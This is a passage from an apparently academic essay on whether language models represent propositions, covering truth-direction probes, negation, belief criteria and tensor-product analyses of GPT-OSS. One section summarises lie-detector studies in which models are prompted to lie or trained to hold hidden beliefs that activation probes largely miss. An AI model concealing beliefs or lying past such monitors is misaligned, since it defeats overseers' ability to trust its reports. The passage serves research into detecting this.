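A name–country pair comes closer to being sentence-like. The vector for Italy can combine with any label, and changing the labels changes who lives there, so the parts are reusable and bound. There may be no single vector for the whole proposition, because its two halves are at different words and the model connects them only when a question makes it compare their labels. That alone should not disqualify the pair, since the words of a written sentence are also in different places.

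The probe does not detect the predicate. It returns LivesIn(Greg, Italy) because it has found a name that goes with a country, and in its small world countries are always places where people live. If, in a passage, Greg had left Italy or had never been there, and the model still bound the two words together, the probe would return the same proposition. It also could not handle "The spy helped the poet", where both parts are people and the meaning depends on who helped whom. Feng and colleagues list the binding of fillers to roles among the things researchers would have to find in a model's vectors before such probes could describe a richer world.

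## Whether networks mark propositions as true or believed

A network can record what a passage says without accepting it as true. It represents acceptance explicitly only if the activation vectors for statements it accepts share a mark, whatever the topic, that the vectors for other statements lack.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe such a mark as a tag that the model attaches to a sentence and then uses in working out what to write. They set four conditions for calling it belief-like, each of which a network can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

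- Accuracy: the tag is usually right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the tags fit together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite tags, rewording a sentence doesn't change its tag, and sentences joined by "and" or "or" have tags too.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the tag works for cities, numbers, people and everything else.
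- Use: the model relies on the tag, so changing it changes what the model writes.

Herrmann and Levinstein make accuracy a condition, even though people have plenty of false beliefs, because they want beliefs to help explain why language models perform so well, and true beliefs explain this better than false ones. They considered requiring only that the tags be reasonable given the training data, but rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods are reasonable for a model trained on much of the internet.

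### Two ways to find a truth direction

Most researchers have looked for the mark along a single direction in the space of activation vectors. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found one by simple averaging. They gave Llama 2 models true and false statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and saved the vector at the full stop, where replacing a false statement's vector with a true one's had shifted the model's verdict. The truth direction is then

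*θ* = (average vector for true statements) − (average vector for false statements).

Differences between statements, such as the name of the city, should largely average out. A probe then classifies a new statement by how far its vector lies along *θ*.

This method needs labels, which nobody can supply for questions that people cannot answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses only the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Subtracting the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" versions, and the average "No" vector from all the "No" versions, removes most of the difference in wording. A linear probe converts the two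 vectors into probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and training minimises the average over all questions of

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term, the square of the smaller probability, penalises uncertain answers. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

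Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. (Most of the other models ignored the misleading examples.)

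However, the formula has no term for truth, so any property that exactly one member of each pair has can bring the loss to zero. The method also doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge.

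### What else the direction might track

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that classified true and false statements very accurately, but none of their statements contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Contrast-consistent search also proved fragile when they reworded sentences with negations.

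One explanation is that the probes had learned to detect plausible text. "France" is a very likely next word after both "Paris is in" and "Paris is not in", but it makes the second sentence false. In Llama-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found that the probability of the text correlated with truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones. They then trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a very likely or a less likely word. These probes did worse than chance on some of the sets of statements where probability and truth diverge.

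The probes they trained on true and false statements did better. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the corresponding statements with "smaller" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words in the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. Since these two subjects have little in common, the larger models seem to represent something more general than plausibility or facts about numbers.

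That general property might still be popularity. Herrmann and Levinstein list "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easily verifiable online" among the properties that coincide with truth on any set of simple, settled facts, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish truth from common belief. Researchers could use popular misconceptions to distinguish the two, but only with independent evidence that the model represents those misconceptions as false. Otherwise, if a probe classified a misconception as true, they could not tell whether it was tracking popular opinion or correctly detecting the model's own mistake.

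Another possibility is that a probe detects whatever the prompt presents as true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi cite a 2025 study by Stefan Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise before a statement could change how the probe classified it. We would expect this from a probe for belief if the model accepted the premise, but also from a probe that detects only what follows from the text so far.

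### How "not" changes the direction

Adding "not" to a statement changes whether it is true but not which things it associates. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for one with "not". For statements about which country a city is in, *t* × *n* is 1 whenever the city is in the country named, so it is the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A network that has recalled where Paris is but has not yet applied the "not" has *t* × *n*, and it still has to combine this with *n* to get *t*. The colour of an Othello disc posed the same kind of problem.

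In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tracked both quantities across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the direction for *t* × *n* accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance in the vectors, and the direction for *t* for only about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the direction for *t* accounted for more than the direction for *t* × *n*.

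These shares can explain why probes fail on negations. A probe that has learned only from affirmative statements cannot tell *t* from *t* × *n*, because the two are equal in all its examples. Suppose that it uses a difference of averages and that the two directions are at right angles. Its score for a statement is then proportional to

*t* × (*a* + *n* × *b*),

where *a* is the variance along the direction for *t* and *b* the variance along the direction for *t* × *n*. For negated statements at layer 7, *a* − *b* is 0.1 − 0.38 = −0.28, so the probe should get them backwards.

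Poulis and colleagues saw the same pattern, though they fitted their probes by regression. They report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities scored close to 0 on the negated ones from layer 4 to layer 10, but worked well in the middle layers.

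The ability also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did not beat chance on any topic for Llama-2-7B, but they beat it on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the weaker models rather than to the probes. However, beating chance is a weak test, and they examined the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Some of the failures may only mean that the layers they tested were too early.

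*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Given a phrase such as "not gas", the models partly suppress concepts related to gas, but they mostly construct a vector for the whole phrase, which promotes liquids and solids. The models have components that process negation correctly, but they often answer questions about it wrongly because attention in late layers favours shortcuts. Disabling that attention greatly improved the answers. These results lend some support to the idea of sentence-like structure, because a vector for "not gas" combines an operator with the concept it applies to.

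### Conjunctions, counting and sums

Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones also work fairly well on simple combinations of statements. Probes that Bao and colleagues trained on single facts beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, though on three topics they did noticeably worse with "or". Poulis and colleagues found that a probe for simple facts about cities also worked well on conjunctions. A probe trained at layer 25 on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on average on statements about cities, including negated and joined ones. This is some of the best evidence that networks mark propositions in a way that does not depend on subject matter.

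The mark was much less reliable when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities already did worse on lists of three. On lists of five it scored 0.57, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

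Such failures may occur because the model marks these statements as true along a different direction, which would count against uniformity. Or the model may not have computed the count, and so may not have classified the statements as true or false at all. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions, so their results don't show which explanation is right. The score of 0.82 suggests that some information was present, but the models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might count more reliably.

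Truth also became readable at different depths, in early layers for simple facts and in later layers for arithmetic and counting. Herrmann and Levinstein would not count this against a model, because they allow a uniform method to look in different layers for different statements, as long as a rule determines where to look. Without such a rule, a researcher who tries every layer until a probe works learns little about what the model believes on a new subject.

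### Changing the mark

To test whether models use the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark gave them two labelled examples, followed by a statement about a Spanish word and the phrase "This statement is:". They then added *θ* to the vectors of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and let the model finish. Let *D* be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For an edited false statement, the effect is

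(*D* edited − *D* false) / (*D* true − *D* false).

An effect of 0 means that the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labeled the false statement true as confidently as it does statements that really are true. When true statements are edited, an effect of 1 means that the model labeled them false as confidently as it does statements that really are false. The table gives the results for directions found by averaging.

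| Source of the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about the sizes of numbers thus largely changed the model's verdict on statements about Spanish words. The effect also depends on how researchers find the direction. In the smaller model, the direction from an ordinary regression probe trained on statements about cities had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19, though such probes classified the Spanish statements about as accurately.

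The direction in the last row of the table came from text that was merely likely or unlikely, with no true or false statements, yet it still had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but they point out that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among these Spanish statements. An effect on these statements therefore doesn't establish that a direction represents truth. Editing negated statements, for which truth and probability diverge, would be a better test.

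A belief should also affect a model's decisions, not just whether it writes "TRUE". In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined tests, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple to take out in the rain. If an investigator shifts the vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then picks the newspaper, it has used the edited state as a belief. Marks and Tegmark's edits changed whether the model labelled a sentence true or false, but their experiment did not include decisions that depended on that label.

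### Supposing, pretending and lying

A mark of belief should stay the same when a model merely plays along with a falsehood. The mark that Poulis and colleagues studied changed after a much smaller change to the prompt. When they put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction separating true from false was almost perpendicular to the one they found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. This could reflect the difference between entertaining a proposition and judging it, but a model that has been asked a question is also preparing an answer, so the new direction may partly reflect whether that answer will be yes or no.

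Pretence is a harder test because the model itself produces the falsehoods. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing lie-detection probes on 8,916 human-checked answers to see whether each probe would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling right answers from wrong ones given by the same character. Both kinds of answer then follow the same character description, so the prompt offers no easy cue for telling them apart.

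A model lies deliberately when it believes one thing and asserts another, and researchers can rarely be sure that a model is doing this. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which Cooney verified in the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told the model to lie, both kinds of activation probe did better on more capable models, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the selection had favoured beliefs that appear there. If the hidden beliefs are real, the probes were largely responding to something else that accompanies prompted lies.

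These experiments test how models distinguish truth from falsehood, whether or not they answer honestly. Testing whether a model distinguishes a belief from a supposition or a goal would require keeping the proposition the same. For example, the model might receive "The spy helped the poet" as a report, as an assumption for an argument and as something to bring about. If the model marks suppositions, the same mark should be recognisable in sentences on other subjects, and replacing it with the mark for belief should make the model later repeat the supposition as fact. A truth direction alone cannot separate these cases, because a supposition may be true and a goal may concern something that is not yet true or false.

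### Whether to call it belief

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that a language model cannot have beliefs because all it does is predict words. They argue that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and we track the truth in many areas because doing so helped us reproduce. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call inferring what a system can do from its training objective the redescription fallacy, and add that chatbots are also trained for purposes other than prediction. Rejecting the objection leaves open whether any language model has beliefs.

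In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models have real internal representations, whose contents can be true or false and which affect behaviour. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests plans and goals, but it is unclear whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. Similarly, if rewording a question reverses a model's answer, there is some reason to doubt that a single belief produced both answers.

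Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models have beliefs. As Millière and Buckner explain their view, we have good reason to say that a model answers questions, because we reliably take it to be doing so, and answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. Even if this is right, it doesn't support explicit representation. Much like Dennett's intentional stance, the argument attributes beliefs to models without examining their internals, so it would apply equally to a model with no truth direction.

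Degrees of belief are even harder to establish. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, in a paper that Millière and Buckner summarise, object to each of the usual ways of measuring them. A model's stated confidence varies with the randomness of text generation. The consistency of repeated answers depends on settings that the user controls. The model's probabilities apply to words, and there is no agreed way to convert the probability of the word "Yes" into a degree of belief in what the answer says.

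The results for simple facts support a more limited claim, that larger models compute whether a familiar statement is true, represent the result in a form that a linear probe can read, and use something very close to it when they judge the statement. This partly meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. The failures with counting, changed instructions and role-play show that the same probe reading does not yet work in all the situations where one would want to know what a model believes.

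### One mark for many propositions

Even a perfect truth direction would not be a set of stored sentences. Suppose that the vector at the end of a statement is

*x* = *c* + *t* × *θ*,

where *c* depends on what the statement says and *t* is 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. A reading along *θ* recovers *t* and ignores *c*. "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain" give the same result, which is what makes the direction general. A record of which of 1,000 independent propositions are true must distinguish 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, while the mark distinguishes two. Everything that separates one true proposition from another must therefore be in *c* or in the weights, and *c* could be an atomic code without making any difference to the reading.

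The mark also has to belong to the right proposition. When each statement ends in its own full stop, the position of the mark shows which statement it belongs to. But if only half of "The spy helped the poet and the poet helped the spy" is true, a mark at the end shows that the conjunction is false without showing which half is false.

Moreover, the mark appears in the experiments only because someone has given the model a statement, and adding *θ* does not change the knowledge stored in the weights. If an investigator added *θ* after "Paris is in Germany" but not after "Paris is in France", the model might well call both sentences true, since nothing in the edit connects its judgment of one with its judgment of the other.

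## Replacing a network's vectors with a symbolic formula

Even if a vector contains a truth mark, the rest of it could be either an atomic code or an arrangement of reusable parts. Probes rarely settle which, because each one detects only a single piece of information. A more demanding test is to write a formula that builds whole vectors from parts, substitute its vectors for the network's own, and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

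### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed such a formula as a general method for putting symbolic structures into networks. Each filler and each role has a vector, and the simplest possible ones for the running example are

*spy* = (1, 0)    *poet* = (0, 1)

*subject* = (1, 0)    *object* = (0, 1)

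Adding the two words gives (1, 1) for both sentences. The tensor product, written ⊗, instead multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The four results form a grid with one row for each number in the filler's vector. Adding the grids for the subject and the object gives a different total for each sentence:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *spy* ⊗ *subject* | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
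| *poet* ⊗ *object* | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Total for "The spy helped the poet" | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| *poet* ⊗ *subject* | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| *spy* ⊗ *object* | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Total for "The poet helped the spy" | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The verb would need a third role, but it is the same in both sentences.

To find the subject, one multiplies each row of the total by the subject vector, number by number, and adds up the results. For the first sentence this gives

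(1 × 1 + 0 × 0, 0 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 0),

which is *spy*. For the second it gives

(0 × 1 + 1 × 0, 1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = (0, 1),

which is *poet*. The object vector recovers the object in the same way. With less tidy role vectors one may have to multiply by something slightly different, but the recovery is still exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

The spy has the same vector whether the spy helps or is helped, unlike in a network with separate units for *spy-as-helper* and *spy-as-helped*. The formula also puts the whole structure in one place, whereas the binding labels that Feng and Steinhardt found leave the two halves of a pair at different words.

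### Fitting the formula to a trained network

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks develop tensor products through training alone. Their method, DISCOVER, extends one that McCoy and other colleagues applied to recurrent networks in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018). They call such structure implicit because it is not built into a network's design. A state with this structure could still be an explicit representation in the sense defined earlier.

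The simplest case is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder converts the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector alone. The vector must therefore contain both the letters and their order.

The analysis starts with a guess about the roles, such as each letter's position counted from the left. The researchers then fit the formula

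vector ≈ *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*

to the encoder's vectors. Here *f* ⊗ *r* is the tensor product of a letter's vector and its role's vector, and Σ means that these products are added up over the whole list. *W* is a table of weights that stretches, rotates and resizes the grid into a vector of the right length, and *b* is a constant vector. Fitting adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* to bring the formula's vectors as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, the researchers give the decoder the formula's vectors for new lists, and count an output as correct only if every letter is right.

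When the roles combined a letter's distance from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. Roles that only counted from the right worked nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that reverses lists. Roles that only counted from the left worked poorly, and so did giving every letter the same role, which discards the order.

These failures matter because a formula that could fit anything would prove nothing. With positions counted from the left, the formula's vectors have to obey equations such as

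vector(Q M Z) − vector(Q S) + vector(V S) = vector(V M Z),

because the contributions of Q and S cancel out. Most ways of turning lists into vectors would violate such equations.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis on four network designs, each trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. (Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z.) With the two-ended roles, 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task had a mean accuracy above 0.99. The twelfth, a transformer that compressed the whole list into one vector before reversing it, had a mean of 0.973. The number of roles doesn't explain the good fit. Lists of this length need only 21 two-ended roles, while another scheme, which identified each position by the letters on either side, had 729 and did worse in every case.

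### What the vector at a full stop contains

Language models don't compress a text into one vector, so McCoy and colleagues chose to study the vectors at the full stop, the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. They took these vectors from five layers in each of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. For each layer, they trained a new network, again called a decoder, to reproduce the sentence from the full stop's vector alone.

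With sentences like "The spy helped the poet", made from 80 nouns and 16 verbs, the decoders reproduced every test sentence. They did just as well when given vectors computed from a formula with the roles subject, verb and object. A single vector can therefore encode who helped whom. But every sentence had the same structure, so the roles could equally have been "second word", "third word" and "fifth word".

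Longer sentences can separate grammar from word order. The ones tested included passives, adjectives and subordinate clauses, as in "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer." The formula fitted the network's vectors for these sentences much better when it used word positions counted from both ends than when it used grammatical positions. This might have been because the decoders had learned to write out words in order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis of each sentence instead, but word order still gave the better fit.

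This result counts against the idea that the vector at the full stop represents a proposition. A code for word order, like binding labels that record only the order of mention, represents the spy differently in the active and passive versions of the same proposition. It is therefore closer to a record of the sentence than to a representation of its meaning. McCoy and colleagues point out that the vectors at other words may contain more grammatical information.

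The decoders also did better with the formula's vectors than with the models' own, often by a wide margin. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, they reproduced 71% of the longer sentences exactly from the model's vectors and 96% from the formula's, although they had trained only on the model's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the decoders had learned to rely on a symbolic structure that the model's vectors contain imperfectly and the formula contains exactly. That is probably part of the explanation, but the formula also has the advantage that the researchers compute its vectors from the sentence itself, so every word is present at full strength, while some words may be only weakly represented in the model's vector. The structure seems to be present on average, but any particular vector may lack part of it.

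### GPT-OSS on six tasks

Since the decoders were new networks, their success doesn't show that language models themselves use the structure. To test whether they do, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks and replaced its vectors throughout each problem, in all 25 layers, except those for the fixed instructions and worked examples. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the substituted vectors. The table gives a simplified example of each task.

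| Task | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 * 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Running code | Apply a function that puts Q at the front to the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
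| Questions | The spy will help the poet. | Will the spy help the poet? |

The researchers compared several hypotheses about what the vector at each word contains. The hypothesis that worked best on all six tasks was that the vector records that word and every earlier word, each paired with a role based on the structure of the task. Under this hypothesis, the vector at "poet" in "The spy helped the poet" would contain five pairs, one for each word so far. One of them ties *spy* to a role meaning "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun". The role depends on both positions because a word such as "tall" should affect the noun it describes differently from other nouns.

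With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.36% of normal on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Its normal accuracy was 0.76 on the syllogisms, 0.94 on the passive and above 0.96 on the rest. However, the researchers scored answers by whether they were right, not by whether they matched GPT-OSS's original answers, so the formula may have led to mistakes on different syllogisms from the ones GPT-OSS normally gets wrong. Reproducing the same mistakes would be better evidence that the formula describes what the model does.

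On the three language tasks, roles based on word order did nearly as well as grammatical ones, so these accuracy figures don't show which kind GPT-OSS relies on.

### Changing one part of the structure

Because the formula is a sum, researchers can also use it to change one filler or role at a time. To turn Q M Z into Q M U, they take the network's own vector, subtract the formula's contribution for Z as the third letter and add its contribution for U as the third letter. Soulos and others introduced this kind of edit in 2020. It changes every number in the vector by a precise amount, so researchers don't have to assume that each letter has its own units. In the list networks that use a single vector, these edits worked almost every time.

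In GPT-OSS, replacing *spy* with *astronaut* means editing the vectors at "spy" and at every later word, since each of those vectors should contain a record of the spy. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time.

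Other edits moved part of a sentence to a new role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted *polite* as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. If the edit worked, GPT-OSS would answer as if it had received "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to change sentences to the present tense, 98% of these edits worked. Moving a whole relative clause, which also required a verb in the answer to change from singular to plural, worked 95.8% of the time.

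When the researchers edited only the vectors at the word being changed, replacing one word with another worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mainly in the vectors at that word, while information about its place in the structure is also spread across the vectors at other words.

A further test separated grammar from word order. In each of these sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth:

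- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

But grammatically, "popular" moves to the object in the first sentence and away from the object in the second. If the edits affected only word order, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. In the present-tense task, each edit always worked on its own kind of sentence and never on the other kind. For some sentences with relative clauses, though, the wrong edit worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other. GPT-OSS is thus sensitive to grammatical structure but doesn't always separate it from word order.

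The edits are strong evidence that later steps use the parts. But McCoy and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each task and did not test whether an edit based on one task's formula would have the right effect in another task. We don't know whether using the formula for the passive to swap the spy and the poet would also change GPT-OSS's answer to who owes whom a favour.

### Combinations that the formula had not met

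A formula like this can fit a network well even if the network's vectors have no shared parts. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, *W* can map each pair to an unrelated vector, so that the vectors for *spy-as-subject* and *spy-as-object* have nothing in common. McCoy and colleagues found that the formula was also a good fit for a network whose encoder gave every pair a random vector.

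They therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. It might, for example, have met *spy* only as an object and the subject role only with other words. If a network builds its vectors from shared parts, the formula should be able to predict the vector for *spy* as subject. If each pair has its own code, it has no basis for a prediction. At best, the decoder could then work out which words are left over and put them in the remaining places at random. There are

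*n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1

ways to put *n* words in *n* places, and only one is right, so the baseline is 1/*n*!. That is 1/2 for two unseen pairs, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. As expected, the formula failed this test on the network with random vectors and passed it on a network that the researchers had built from tensor products.

With more unseen pairs, the formula did much better than the baseline on 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task in the list networks, the exception being the interleaving transformer. It also did much better on the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, except in some of the earliest layers, and on all six GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic. In the arithmetic examples used to tune the method, accuracy with two unseen pairs was 0.43, below the baseline of 0.5.

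The test often worked only with a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. In the three models where the researchers tested the full-stop vectors both ways, accuracy on unseen pairs was 0 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The result still stands, because the penalty could not create shared parts in a network whose codes were unrelated. But the comparison shows that a good fit to familiar combinations is weak evidence by itself.

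This is good evidence that these vectors have reusable parts. But the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula, so the result doesn't show whether the networks themselves can handle new combinations. That task is harder, and networks often fail at it. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that training may produce well-structured vectors only for combinations that appear in the training data.

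### Do the parts of a sum cause anything?

In the simple example, one can still see the spy and the poet in the total because each has its own row. With most vectors this is impossible. If *spy* is (2, 1), *poet* is (1, 3), *subject* is (1, 1) and *object* is (1, −1), then the grids are:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *spy* ⊗ *subject* | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| *poet* ⊗ *object* | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
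| Total | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |

Every number in the total now depends on both words. Multiplying the rows by the subject vector and halving the results still gives (2, 1), the vector for *spy*.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, deny that a tensor product has parts in the relevant sense, because only the total is physically present. On their view, the grid for *spy* as subject is only something a mathematician can calculate from the total, so it can't cause anything. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, again argues that Smolensky's solution fails. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, also takes the Classical side, arguing from the systematic way that honeybees navigate.

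The edits to GPT-OSS test this objection. Suppose *nurse* is (0, 2). Its grid as subject has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 2). Subtracting the spy's grid from the total and adding the nurse's gives the rows (1, −1) and (5, −1). The subject vector now recovers *nurse*, while the object vector still recovers *poet*. McCoy and colleagues made edits of this kind to GPT-OSS, and its answers changed as predicted about 90% of the time. If changing one component reliably changes only the behaviour that should depend on it, we have the usual experimental grounds for calling that component a cause.

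A defender of the objection could reply that the researchers changed the whole vector, and that any vector can be split into a sum in endlessly many ways. The total in the table is also the sum of one grid with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and another with rows (2, 0) and (3, −3), but nobody would call those grids parts of the sentence. The split into *spy* and *poet* is special because the same components predict the vectors and the effects of edits in many sentences, including sentences with unseen combinations. The arithmetic of networks also supports this split, because the next layer begins with weighted sums, and a weighted sum of a total equals the total of the weighted sums of its components. The spy's component therefore makes its own contribution to each result, even if no unit carries it separately.

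Fodor and McLaughlin's other arguments are harder to test this way. They argued that a network has to extract the parts from a vector before it can use them. DISCOVER can't show whether this is true, because it describes a network's vectors but not the operations that later layers perform on them.

They also demanded that systematicity follow necessarily from a system's architecture. Hadley disputes this appeal to necessity, and doubts that any existing network would do better than Smolensky's if their analysis were right. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini uses Smolensky's model to argue that a network can be systematic without implementing a Classical system.

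In the list networks, structure seems to depend on the task as well as the architecture. McCoy and colleagues trained the same four designs to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. A formula that gave every letter the same role fitted these networks' vectors fairly well. Fodor and McLaughlin are therefore right that these architectures don't guarantee structured representations. But the contrast with the tasks that depend on order supports the idea that training can produce them.

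### Approximating symbols or implementing them

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly. They call this view limitivism, after Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approach symbol systems in the limit. They leave open what the limit is, which might be endless training, an infinitely large network, perfectly precise numbers or the absence of noise.

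Their main reason is that the substitutions and edits usually work but sometimes fail. An exact symbol system would respond correctly to every edit, while GPT-OSS did so about 90% of the time. They also cite the decoders that did better with the formula's vectors, as expected if the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure. They think the deviations could be just noise, but could also help networks combine strict rules with looser statistical judgments.

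The edits show that the structure is more than a convenient description of the networks' outputs. An eliminativist, who thinks that theories of cognition can do without symbols, could still accept all these numbers and call the formula a rough summary, because nearly one edit in ten failed and the full-stop vectors followed word order better than grammar. The eliminativist could add that a short symbolic program could solve every task, so any system that did the tasks well would have to keep track of the relevant structure. This is a fair point, but a system could do that with a separate code for each word and position, and the results on unseen combinations are evidence against such codes in most of the networks.

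Implementationists think that networks can handle structure only by running a symbol system. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, defended Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against critics who relied on models like Smolensky's. An implementationist could treat the same failures as imperfections in the hardware, since the voltages in a computer chip are never exact either, and decoding improved when the formula removed the noise. But a chip can run a program exactly because it restores its voltages to clear zeros and ones as it works, and nobody has shown that GPT-OSS corrects its vectors this way. An implementation also needs the right operations, and these experiments examined only the representations.

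The approximate view therefore fits the evidence about these vectors best, but almost any result short of perfect success or complete failure would fit it too. It would be more informative if it predicted which edits will fail, or how quickly failures become rarer as networks get larger.

### What the researchers supplied

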